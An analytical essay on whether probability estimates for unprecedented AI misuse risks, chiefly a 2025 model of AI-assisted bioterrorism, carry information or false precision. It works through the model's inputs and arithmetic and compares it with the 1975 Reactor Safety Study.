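# Numerical estimates of unprecedented AI misuse risks: information or false precision

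## What is being estimated, and what the dispute is about

In 2025 several research groups published probabilities and expected losses for harms that people might cause using AI. Some of these harms, such as ransomware attacks, are common. Others have never happened, and the usual example is an epidemic that one person starts on purpose. Critics, many of them from safety science (the study of accidents in fields such as nuclear power and aviation), object that putting a number on an unprecedented event makes a guess look more reliable than it is. Defenders reply that people guess anyway, and that stories and phrases like "low risk" obscure the guess so that nobody can dispute it.

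### One question in two forms

Harvard's Belfer Center uses a story to raise the question of whether a lone attacker with AI could set off an epidemic. It asks readers to imagine a plague created by someone with minimal training, "only determination and technology". *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes a more detailed story used in a February 2025 exercise, in which the non-profit NTI and the Munich Security Conference gave senior leaders a fictional pandemic to manage. In that scenario, an extremist group uses AI tools to engineer a new enterovirus, which causes more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

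*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15% a year (range 0.02% to 1.4%). It estimates that this chance would rise to 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) if AI systems reached certain abilities and nobody took countermeasures. "Lone" attackers include groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An "epidemic" is an outbreak of a transmissible disease with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

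The stories let a minister rehearse a response by asking who would notice first, who would have to act and what they would lack. The exercise includes figures, but none of them is a probability, so a participant could leave believing that such a pandemic happens once a decade or once in a hundred thousand years. The detail makes the probability harder to judge, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but also less likely. An enterovirus from an extremist group is only one of many ways an engineered pandemic could begin.

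By contrast, the estimate of "0.15% a year" doesn't specify a virus, an attacker or a point at which anyone could step in. The higher figure, "1% a year", is conditional. It holds only if a randomised trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and if AI also helps such people draw up attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. Quoted without those conditions, it looks like a forecast, which is a different and more alarming claim.

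Risks can also be assessed without precise numbers. A qualitative assessment, according to a paper from the Hoover Institution, describes a risk as "small", for example, or as bigger than some other risk. The UK's National Risk Register places each threat on a grid using bands of likelihood and impact. Much of the dispute about numerical estimates is over whether these coarser forms leave out information that anyone needs.

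### The parts of an estimate

Narrative scenarios and quantitative causal models both rest on a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what result. A narrative scenario presents the threat model as a sequence of events, without probabilities. A quantitative causal model assigns numbers to the steps and combines them into an estimate of risk. The dispute is narrower than it sounds, because a quantitative estimate also needs a scenario. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a comprehensive picture of risk requires scenarios, and that weighing real trade-offs also requires estimates. Critics of quantification would accept the first claim but contest the second.

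An analyst estimating AI misuse usually starts with the baseline risk, the risk when attackers have no significant help from AI, and then applies the uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance, scale or speed of success that comes from using AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates three forms of uplift: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after richer and better-defended victims. For cybercrime, the baseline can be drawn partly from incident data and past cases. For a deliberate epidemic, there are no cases to count, and any error in the baseline carries through to the result. Righetti assumes AI help that multiplies the risk about sevenfold, which raises a baseline of 0.15% to about 1%. If the baseline were a tenth as large, the same uplift would give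 about 0.1%.

When data are lacking, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) have each expert first estimate alone and write down the reasons. The group then discusses the answers, each expert may revise, and the organisers combine the second-round estimates. For every quantity, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. One model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time effort.

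*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a simpler survey, which asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters directly about the final event, an epidemic of human origin that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The survey asked about a deadlier event than Righetti's estimate covers, with a wider set of possible causes, so the 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% could differ even if the people who produced them agree.

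The brackets around such figures are credible intervals. A 90% credible interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% probability of containing the true value. To get one for a whole model, Righetti used Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each input from that input's range, combines the values into one result, and repeats this 100,000 times. The 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5,000 and highest 5,000 results. Touzet and colleagues list the technique among the remedies for scarce data. That seems to overstate its value a little, because the simulation carries the analyst's uncertainty about the inputs through to the answer but adds no knowledge about viruses or attackers.

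### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Most of this work borrows its idea of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper by two consultants who had worked on nuclear safety. They hold that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario *s* therefore comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the complete list of these triplets:

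R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The more familiar definition multiplies the probability by the damage to get a single number, the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick think this is misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. Righetti's baseline, for example, is about 2,000 expected deaths a year, but the toll would be zero in nearly every year, and the model's range for a year with an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. A hazard that reliably killed 2,000 people every year would have the same expected toll but call for very different preparations.

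Kaplan and Garrick prefer to draw a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. Because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies, their full answer is a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence attached. They accept that one can reduce this family to a single figure, but say that doing so loses a great deal of information.

An obvious objection is that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick concede this, but note that it applies equally to any alternative. They propose adding an entry for "other" scenarios, whose probability the analyst estimates from the fact that none of them has yet occurred. That fact is some evidence for a type of reactor with a long operating record, but much weaker evidence for AI systems whose abilities change from one year to the next.

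### Two readings of probability

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of "probability." A *frequency* is the share of repeated trials in which something happens, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. A *probability*, in their usage, measures a state of knowledge, or a degree of belief. To give the scale a meaning, they imagine drawing a coupon blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have, before the draw, that the number will be 632 or less. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow has that same confidence that it will win, although the race will take place only once.

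For an event with no precedent, only the second reading is available. Read as a frequency, 0.15% a year would mean one such epidemic in about 670 years. Nobody has watched for that long, and the years would not be repeated trials of one experiment, because laboratory methods, AI systems and the number of trained people keep changing. A record with no such events can still set a ceiling on the rate, as Murray and colleagues point out for biological weapons. Suppose fifty comparable years have passed without a lone attacker causing an epidemic. An annual rate of 6% is then hard to believe, because the chance of fifty such years would be below one in twenty. But at 1% a year the chance is about 60%, and at 0.15% it is about 93%, so we cannot use the record to tell Righetti's two figures apart.

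So a figure like 0.15% expresses what someone believes given their evidence, but it isn't arbitrary. Parts of the calculation, such as the number of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, rest on ordinary statistics, and Kaplan and Garrick insist that two rational people with identical information must reach the same figure. They also say that, when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". This is too strong, because rival methods separately measure how far the evidence supports a claim (belief) and how far it fails to rule the claim out (plausibility).

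A related distinction is between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, as in the roll of a known die, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, as when nobody has told you what is on the die's faces. You might give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss both for a coin that has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. The uncertainty about the tested coin is nearly all chance, and further tosses would teach you little. The uncertainty about the bent coin is mostly ignorance, and a hundred tosses could change your estimate completely. A range for each coin's long-run frequency of heads can show this difference, but a single figure cannot.

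The ranges in AI misuse models almost entirely reflect a lack of knowledge. In Murray and colleagues' method, the intervals show how unsure an expert is about an average but leave out how much real attacks vary around it. They acknowledge that the method therefore probably understates the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

Uncertainty about how often an event occurs matters even to someone who wants a single number. Kaplan and Garrick show that the probability of an event on the next trial is the average of all the frequencies one thinks possible, each weighted by how strongly one believes in it. When the range stretches much further upwards than downwards, this average lies well above the median. Suppose that 0.15% is the median of a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a scale where equal steps are equal multiples) with 90% of its weight between 0.02% and 1.4%.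 The average is then roughly 0.35%. Even if everyone accepts the inputs, the probability of the epidemic could therefore be given as 0.15% or 0.35%, which differ by a factor of about two.

### False precision and error

Critics often conflate inaccuracy with false precision. An estimate is inaccurate if it is far from the truth, and falsely precise if it is stated more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports. It can have either fault without the other. Suppose the true annual risk of a lone-attacker epidemic is 5%. Righetti's baseline range of 0.02% to 1.4% would then be inaccurate, but it spans a factor of seventy and may be an honest report of what the evidence suggested. Now suppose the true risk is 0.15%, and someone with no knowledge of biology guessed that figure. The guess would be accurate by luck but still falsely precise, because nothing the person knew favoured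 0.15% over 0.01% or 2%.

Extra digits are the easiest kind of false precision to spot. Righetti gives the 90% interval for baseline deaths as 146 to 35,000 a year, but no evidence about bioterrorism could distinguish 146 from 150. Murray and colleagues, who also use language models as stand-ins for experts, tell the models not to "just use round increments". This instruction may stop a model from defaulting to 20% or 50%, but it also produces answers that look better informed than they are. Neither practice does much harm when the figure comes with a wide range.

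A range that is too narrow is a more serious problem and harder to see. The intervals that Murray and colleagues collect reflect an expert's uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". If the model leaves out a route to the harm, or treats two linked steps as independent, the interval does not widen to account for the error. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving numbers too much weight, especially when they seem precise.

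### Three senses in which a number can inform

Whether such estimates are "information" depends on what one wants from them, and people in this debate want at least three things.

One way a number can inform is by prediction, which means coming closer to the truth, over many questions, than a crude guess such as "the same as the past rate". Nobody can check this directly for an epidemic that has never happened. Even if one occurred next year, that would not refute a figure of 0.15%, since events with that probability do sometimes happen. The evidence has to come from similar estimates whose outcomes are known.

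An estimate can also be useful by improving a decision. Kaplan and Garrick hold that a risk can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only together with the costs and benefits of the available options. A rough estimate may therefore be enough if every value in its range favours the same option. Even an accurate estimate is useless for this purpose if it would change nobody's choice. Small differences matter near a threshold. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, which is also the threshold for "severe harm" that the report takes from OpenAI's safety framework. The median answers of the report's eleven outside reviewers imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death. That is below the threshold, although the two results hardly differ given the width of the ranges.

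The third is to show where people disagree, which a number can do even when everyone is wrong. Murray and colleagues base much of their case for publishing cyberattack figures on this sense. They hope that specific numbers will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now, so showing that the figures are unfit for decisions does not by itself answer their case. Numbers exposed this kind of disagreement among Righetti's reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Their median answers were close to Righetti's own, but for several of the inputs, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap at all, so at least one of those ranges must miss the true value.

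## How an estimate is built: a bioterrorism model worked through

Righetti reaches the figure of 0.15% a year by multiplication. He starts with everyone who might have the training and the money to build a virus. He cuts that number down to those who could do the laboratory work, then to those who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, and then to those who would try. That leaves an expected number of attacks a year, which two further quantities turn into epidemics and deaths:

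expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

He works out A, L, O and R separately for three groups and adds the results. The groups are people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("STEM graduates"), and other adults. The first group is small and skilled, while the other two are very large and mostly unskilled, so a tool that helps beginners changes each group's contribution to the total by a very different amount.

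### The six inputs

He rates the evidence as good for A and D, middling for O, and poor for L, R and E. But he chose every value himself after considering several candidates.

**A is the number of people.** US statistics record about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16, rather than by the full 45 year-groups still of working age, because fewer people took these degrees in the past and because skills fade. He keeps the roughly 60% who could afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to get from the US to the world, which gives about 87,000 people. After checking against private sources, he settles on 150,000, so even the best-documented input nearly doubled through judgement. Similar steps give 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others.

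**L is the share who could make the virus**, assuming it is about as hard to make as influenza and they have a working laboratory and nobody trying to stop them. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed. The one published estimate he found, from Rose and colleagues in 2024, used a panel of twelve experts, who gave 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. A survey he helped to run implied about 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for STEM graduates. As a rough check, he took error rates for routine tasks from a standard method of assessing human reliability, which gave 13% and 0.02%. Rates from surgery, pipetting and glider flying gave 65% to 97% for experts, which he treats as upper limits. He chose 20% for people with doctorates and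 1% for STEM graduates.

L also depends on a guess about persistence, since someone who gives up after a month has less chance than someone who keeps going for a year. He concludes that the number still trying roughly halves each time the duration doubles, based on case studies of terrorist plots and the survey, with data on diets and New Year's resolutions as a sanity check. At that rate, about 8% of those who put in one month would last twelve. In the survey answers, this persistent minority accounted for most of the STEM graduates' chance of success. AI would therefore have to speed beginners up a great deal within the first three to six months to raise the whole group's success rate by much.

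Trials can replace some of this guesswork. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial similar to the one Righetti imagined. Researchers randomly assigned novices to work on five laboratory tasks with language models or with the internet only, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. In Righetti's version, participants would start from scratch and finish the whole job in three months, so success rates on the separate tasks would not translate directly into L.

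Tests done at a computer are even further away. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That gain of twelve percentage points is similar in size to his ten-point condition, but it concerns answers and code, and someone who gets more of those right may still fail in the lab. The gain also disappeared on the one test where participants received the key scientific paper (scores of 0.53 with the models and 0.58 without), so finding the information may have been most of the difficulty on that test.

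**O** is the share who would overcome practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti estimates it from reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to supply a rate. In a database of terrorist attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent got one, or 21%. His lower bound comes from plots against US presidents, where 2 of 32 at least injured the target. His upper bound comes from sophisticated heists, where 18 of 23 succeeded.

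These rates cannot go into the formula unadjusted, because L and O are linked. People who manage a very hard laboratory job are probably unusually able and determined, and so more likely than average to manage the rest. The model needs the chance of practical success *given* laboratory success. Multiplying the unadjusted rates would make the answer too low, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. He therefore raises O by judgement, but the report is inconsistent about how far. For STEM graduates, it gives 50% in the text, 26% in one table and 33% in another.

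**R** is the share who would try in a given year, where trying means spending at least a month working towards an epidemic. This input has the weakest support. One of the report's main comparisons is again with plots to kill a US president. The text puts these at 32 per 400 million person-years, which is more than thirty times too high. The appendix correctly gives one per 400 million, since 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly eighty years comes to about one per 430 million person-years.

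The same gap appears in the final values. The main tables give STEM graduates a rate of 0.03 per million a year, while the appendix concludes with one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, with an upper limit of 0.02. Applied to all 20 million graduates, the larger figure implies 0.6 serious attempts a year, or 18 over thirty years. He counts about two from case studies. Some hidden attempts are likely, and he reports that for the poison ricin some specialists put the true rate at more than thirty times the public record, but the model's 0.03 can be right only if many attempts went unnoticed.

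Righetti estimates E, the chance that a release causes an epidemic, by multiplying three judgements (40%, 50% and 80%) to get 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He relies heavily on private conversations and withholds the details because they could help an attacker. That seems the right decision, but it means outsiders can't check the number. The survey didn't help with this estimate because its respondents split into two camps.

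**D** is the number of deaths if an epidemic occurs. Most of the averages he derives from records of natural epidemics since 1600 fall between 1 and 4.5 million deaths. Much of that comes from a small chance of enormous epidemics. Excluding those above 100 million deaths lowers the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. He uses 2.5 million, with a range of 0.1 to 10 million.

### The arithmetic

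The table uses the central values from the report's summary table. "After" means after AI systems have passed both of his thresholds, one for laboratory help and one for planning help, but before anyone adds safeguards.

| Group | People (A) | Could make it (L) | Would get past other obstacles (O) | Would try, per million a year (R) | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates, before | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0060 |
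| Biology doctorates, after | 150,000 | 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0121 |
| STEM graduates, before | 20 million | 1% | 33% | 0.03 | 0.0020 |
| STEM graduates, after | 20 million | 11% | 33% | 0.06 | 0.0436 |
| Others, before | 200 million | 0.1% | 33% | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| Others, after | 200 million | 1% | 33% | 0.02 | 0.0132 |

The "before" rows add up to 0.0087 attacks a year and the "after" rows to 0.0688. Multiplying these by the 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic gives an annual epidemic risk of 0.17% before and 1.4% after. The published results are 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) before and about 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) after. Righetti's web summary gives the same central figures.

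The summary table labels O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of the report defines it as the share who succeed, which is the reading used here. Only that reading fits his argument that trained biologists, who can give a more plausible reason for what they are doing, get past the obstacles more often than novices. Following the label would give almost the same baseline, 0.17%, because the errors for the different groups happen to offset one another, and an "after" figure of 2.4%. The values in his more detailed tables (65% and 26% for O, and 0.05% for the others' L before AI) give 0.15% and 1.1%, so they are probably close to the ones he used.

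The death figures match less closely. Multiplying 0.17% and 1.4% by 2.5 million gives about 4,300 and 34,000 deaths a year, but he publishes 2,000 and 14,000. The main reason is that 2.5 million is an average, while his published results are medians from the simulation. A lognormal curve with 90% of its probability between 0.1 and 10 million has an average of about 2.7 million but a median of 1 million. Multiplying by 1 million instead gives 1,700 and 14,000, very close to his results.

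This matters because he calls the results "expected deaths", and an expectation is an average. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal too, his published ranges imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year before and 58,000 after. With nothing else in the model changed, the increase would be about 50,000 expected deaths a year, rather than the 12,000 he reports.

For the probabilities, two smaller effects nearly offset each other. First, several of his central values are above the middle of their ranges, so for the doctorates the hand calculation gives a 0.6% chance of an attack each year, while the simulation gives 0.35%. Second, combining the groups raises the simulated figure. His figures for the three groups (0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%) sum to 0.5%, but his figure for all of them combined is 1%. When a few high values dominate, the median of a total can be far above the sum of the medians.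 Suppose two groups each contribute 0.01, 0.1 or 1, with equal chances. Each median is 0.1, so the medians sum to 0.2. But five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one group at 1, so the median of the total is 1.01.

### Absolute and relative estimates

R could be wrong by a factor of ten for everybody, since Righetti's own range for STEM graduates runs from a tenth of his central value to ten times it. If ten times as many people would try, the risk is 1.7% a year before AI help and about 14% after. If a tenth as many would, it is 0.017% before and 0.14% after. In both cases, AI still multiplies the risk by about eight.

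Anything that scales all three groups equally, both before and after, cancels when we divide one result by the other. E and D cancel entirely. So does any error in A, O or R that is the same for every group. What remains is

risk after ÷ risk before = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃

where each *w* is a group's share of the baseline risk and each *m* is the number of times AI multiplies that group's contribution. For the doctorates *m* is 2, because L doubles. For STEM graduates it is 22, because L rises elevenfold and R doubles, and for the others it is 20. The shares are about 70%, 23% and 8%, so the ratio is 0.70 × 2 + 0.23 × 22 + 0.08 × 20, or roughly 8. If we accept his three multipliers, the ratio has to lie between 2 and 22 whatever values the other inputs take. His baseline probability, by contrast, has a range that spans a factor of seventy.

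This also explains why the published "before" and "after" ranges overlap heavily. Most of the uncertainty is common to both. Both figures are low if few people would try and high if many would, but within the model the risk rises in either case.

The relative estimate is less reliable when an error affects only one group. If R is ten times higher for the doctorates alone, AI raises the risk from 1.3% to 3.5%, less than threefold, but if R is ten times lower for them alone, the risk rises eighteenfold, from 0.065% to 1.2%. The discrepancy over STEM graduates matters for the same reason. With the appendix's rate of one in a billion, and the same proportional cut for the others, the baseline falls only to 0.12% while the "after" figure falls from 1.4% to 0.28%, so AI multiplies the risk by a little over two.

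The multipliers are also partly judgement. The trial in Righetti's scenario would directly measure only one of them, the rise in L for STEM graduates from 1% to 11%. That change alone raises the annual risk from 0.17% to 0.57%. He then assumes that AI would also help the other two groups in the laboratory, which raises it to 0.81%, and that twice as many people outside the doctorate group would try once they heard that success had become easier, which raises it to 1.4%. About a third of the total increase therefore comes from the effect the trial would measure. The planning threshold adds nothing to the increase, because Righetti keeps O the same. He assumes that better planning roughly cancels out the lower average ability of the additional people who would get through the laboratory stage. He may well be right, but he has no measurement of either effect.

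In his tests, raising only L for STEM graduates to 10% keeps the estimated toll below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their R to one per million keeps it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000. He considers such interactions between inputs hard to measure and warns that leaving them out could badly understate the risk.

D no longer cancels out if AI changes it. In a second scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses, so he raises the central death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million and E from 20% to 30%. His median rises to 52,000 deaths a year, 26 times the baseline, although the chance of an epidemic is only about nine times as high.

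A ratio is not enough to decide whether a risk deserves attention, since eight times a negligible risk may still be negligible. Anyone weighing the cost of a safeguard needs the absolute increase in risk, which requires estimates of R, E and D. But someone asking how much difference a new AI system makes can use the ratio and avoid much of the guessing about how common would-be attackers are.

### The eleven reviewers

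Righetti's reviewers went through the model in March and April 2025. He advised them to spend about five hours on it, and paid the specialists $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) without AI help and 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%) with it. Their median estimates of deaths were 2,000 without AI help and 8,000 with it.

That is close to his own answer, but the reviewers were hardly independent of him. They gave quick first estimates after an opening section, then made their main estimates while working through a draft that set out his evidence and reasoning for each input. They entered their ranges into an interactive copy of his model, which had the same six inputs and three groups and used lognormal curves by default. They saw what their inputs implied before giving a final overall estimate, and could revise their answers after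 seeing a summary of one another's. He acknowledges that this risked anchoring them, since people tend to stay near a number they have seen, and says he accepted the risk so that they would have more detailed information. If the model leaves out a route to the harm or divides people up in an unhelpful way, all eleven will have the same fault in their estimates unless they corrected for it in their overall estimate.

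He took steps to limit the problem. He sought out specialists whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys, picked the superforecasters without his knowing their opinions. Reviewers could depart from the model in their overall estimates, and several did. Still, their agreement on the baseline is only weak evidence that 0.15% is about right. Their disagreements are more informative because they arose despite the anchoring.

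Some of those disagreements concern judgements on which the relative estimate depends. The model assumes that people with doctorates make attempts at ten times the rate of STEM graduates, but four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to such violence, and two thought they were more likely. Three declined to raise R in the AI scenario, one calling it "too speculative". The specialists' medians reflect this caution. Their estimate of the risk triples, from 0.2% to 0.6%, whereas his rises sevenfold, and their estimate of deaths rises only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each figure is a median of separate answers, so every specialist may have expected a larger increase than the medians suggest. Still, the specialists were closer to him on the size of today's risk than on how much AI would add to it, which is the question he built the model to answer.

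The institute's earlier survey offers a less anchored comparison, because its respondents had not seen his figures. Their medians rose from 0.3% to about 2% in the scenario he considers closest to his own. But the survey was not independent evidence, because he had drawn on its answers when choosing L, O and R.

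## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and what became of its numbers

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when they wanted to estimate the probability that a large reactor's core would melt, an accident that no commercial water-cooled plant had yet suffered. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident sequences and computes their frequencies and consequences. The US regulator disowned the study's headline number in 1979 but later based much of its safety work on the study's method. Both people who distrust such numbers and people who use them can therefore cite the study as a precedent.

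### Why the regulator wanted a probability

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1957 one of its laboratories estimated that an accident in which the main safety systems failed could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts on how likely this was and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US nuclear regulator, reports that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would support the idea that such a number could be found.

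A 1965 update, which accounted for larger reactors, raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC looked for probabilities to put this figure in context, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts. A contractor with little operating data could conclude only that the rate was at most one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation. Another estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹⁶ a year. (Bartel attributes this optimistic range to the contractor.) At the extremes, the two estimates differ by a factor of twenty trillion. The AEC did not publish the update.

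By the early 1970s the AEC could no longer avoid the question. Engineers had realised in 1966 that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. The AEC could therefore no longer argue that even the worst accident would release nothing, and had to argue instead that such an accident was very improbable. In 1971 a court told it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental statements. Senator Mike Gravel had already asked for the unpublished update of the AEC's 1957 report, and a lawyer for antinuclear groups later threatened to sue for it. The AEC's general manager hoped that a new study would "bury" the 1957 report. Commissioner James Ramey worried about what the new study might show: "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

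From the start, the study's sponsor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had a strong interest in a low estimate of the risk. The AEC chose Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead it, and he warned that the result would lack precision.

### From valves to a meltdown

Commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which is compatible with a rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years but also with one in 200. Rasmussen's team did have plenty of records of failed pumps, pipes and valves, so it divided the accident into failures like these and combined them using two kinds of diagram.

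An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches at each safety system, according to whether that system works. The probabilities for those branches come from fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

Take a simple example with invented numbers. A pipe springs a leak once in 100 reactor-years. Emergency pumps must then inject water, and another system must go on cooling the core afterwards. The fault tree for injection has two routes to failure: both of two pumps fail, or the one valve they share sticks shut. Each pump fails on 1 occasion in 100, so if the pumps fail independently, both fail on 1 in 10,000. The valve sticks on 4 in 10,000. Probabilities multiply where several things must all go wrong (an "and" gate), and small probabilities roughly add where any one of them is enough (an "or" gate). Injection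 therefore fails on about 5 occasions in 10,000. Suppose that another fault tree gives the same figure for the later cooling. The event tree then has three paths:

| After the leak (0.01 a year) | Outcome | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Injection works, later cooling works | Core survives | about 0.01 |
| Injection works, later cooling fails | Core melts | 0.01 × 0.9995 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000005 |
| Injection fails | Core melts | 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.000005 |

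The two paths that end in a core melt have a combined frequency of one in 100,000 reactor-years, although nobody had to estimate the chance of anything rarer than 1 in 2,500. The method can therefore produce probabilities far smaller than anyone could measure from experience.

It is also how the method goes wrong, because the result depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic making the same mistake twice. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Both pumps would then fail about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and the estimated rate of core melts would double to one in 50,000 reactor-years.

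A case from the study shows how much judgement this took. Some reactors have three backup lines for feedwater, and workers test the valves on each line every month. Rasmussen's team put the chance that workers would leave one line's valves closed after a test at 1 in 100. If such mistakes were independent, all three lines would be closed one time in a million. The team assumed the mistakes were linked and arrived at 3 in 100,000, thirty times as high. The AEC's own regulatory staff argued for about 1 in 100,000 in their comments on the draft (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). Both sides accepted the 1 in 100 for a single line but disagreed about how much one mistake makes the next more likely.

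### One in 20,000, and the meteorites

The team analysed one plant of each main type, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. Its final figure was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. A pamphlet by Friends of the Earth relayed the charge that officials had skewed the study to reach a predetermined conclusion. Wellock reports that the AEC did expect Rasmussen to confirm the traditional estimate of one in a million, but the 1974 draft gave one in 17,000, about sixty times worse.

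The estimates of deaths were more welcome. The team analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data, and concluded that the most likely core melt would kill nobody. It estimated the chance of ten or more deaths at one in 3 million per reactor-year, and the chance of 1,000 or more at one in 100 million. The worst case was 3,300 deaths, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year.

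The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in January 1975, published the final version that October. The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) sets the reactors beside other hazards:

| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
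| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The Reactor Safety Study puts a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. Notes under its charts give the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of five either way.

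The table's rate for aeroplane crashes comes largely from counting crashes, while its rates for reactors and deadly meteorites come from calculations about events that nobody had seen. The reactor figures also cover only deaths soon after the accident. At a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the calculation gives fewer than ten early deaths. A separate table gives 170 extra cancers a year at the same probability, most of them over a few decades, which would be about 5,000 over thirty years. The summary says these would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cases a year expected in the same population without the accident.

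A reader who stopped at the meteorite comparison would also have missed the summary's estimate, several pages later, of the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country: 1 in 200 a year for 100 reactors. Over twenty years, that comes to almost 10%.

### The critics

The regulatory staff who reviewed the draft in 1974 mostly agreed with Rasmussen. They thought the risk was very low and the draft's core-melt frequency was "substantially higher than reality", partly because the team had overestimated the chance of large leaks by a factor of ten or even a hundred. But they thought that using the median instead of the mean made the accident probabilities too low by about a factor of two, the same gap that separates Righetti's published deaths from an expected toll. They also listed topics the team had left out or passed over quickly. They called the treatment of earthquakes too shallow to justify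 its conclusions, and asked whether anyone had considered a fire in a cable room, which might disable several systems at once.

Four months later, on 22 March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. It disabled several systems that were supposed to back one another up. The operators improvised, and the core survived. The team added an analysis of the fire to its final report but still didn't include fire among the important causes of accidents.

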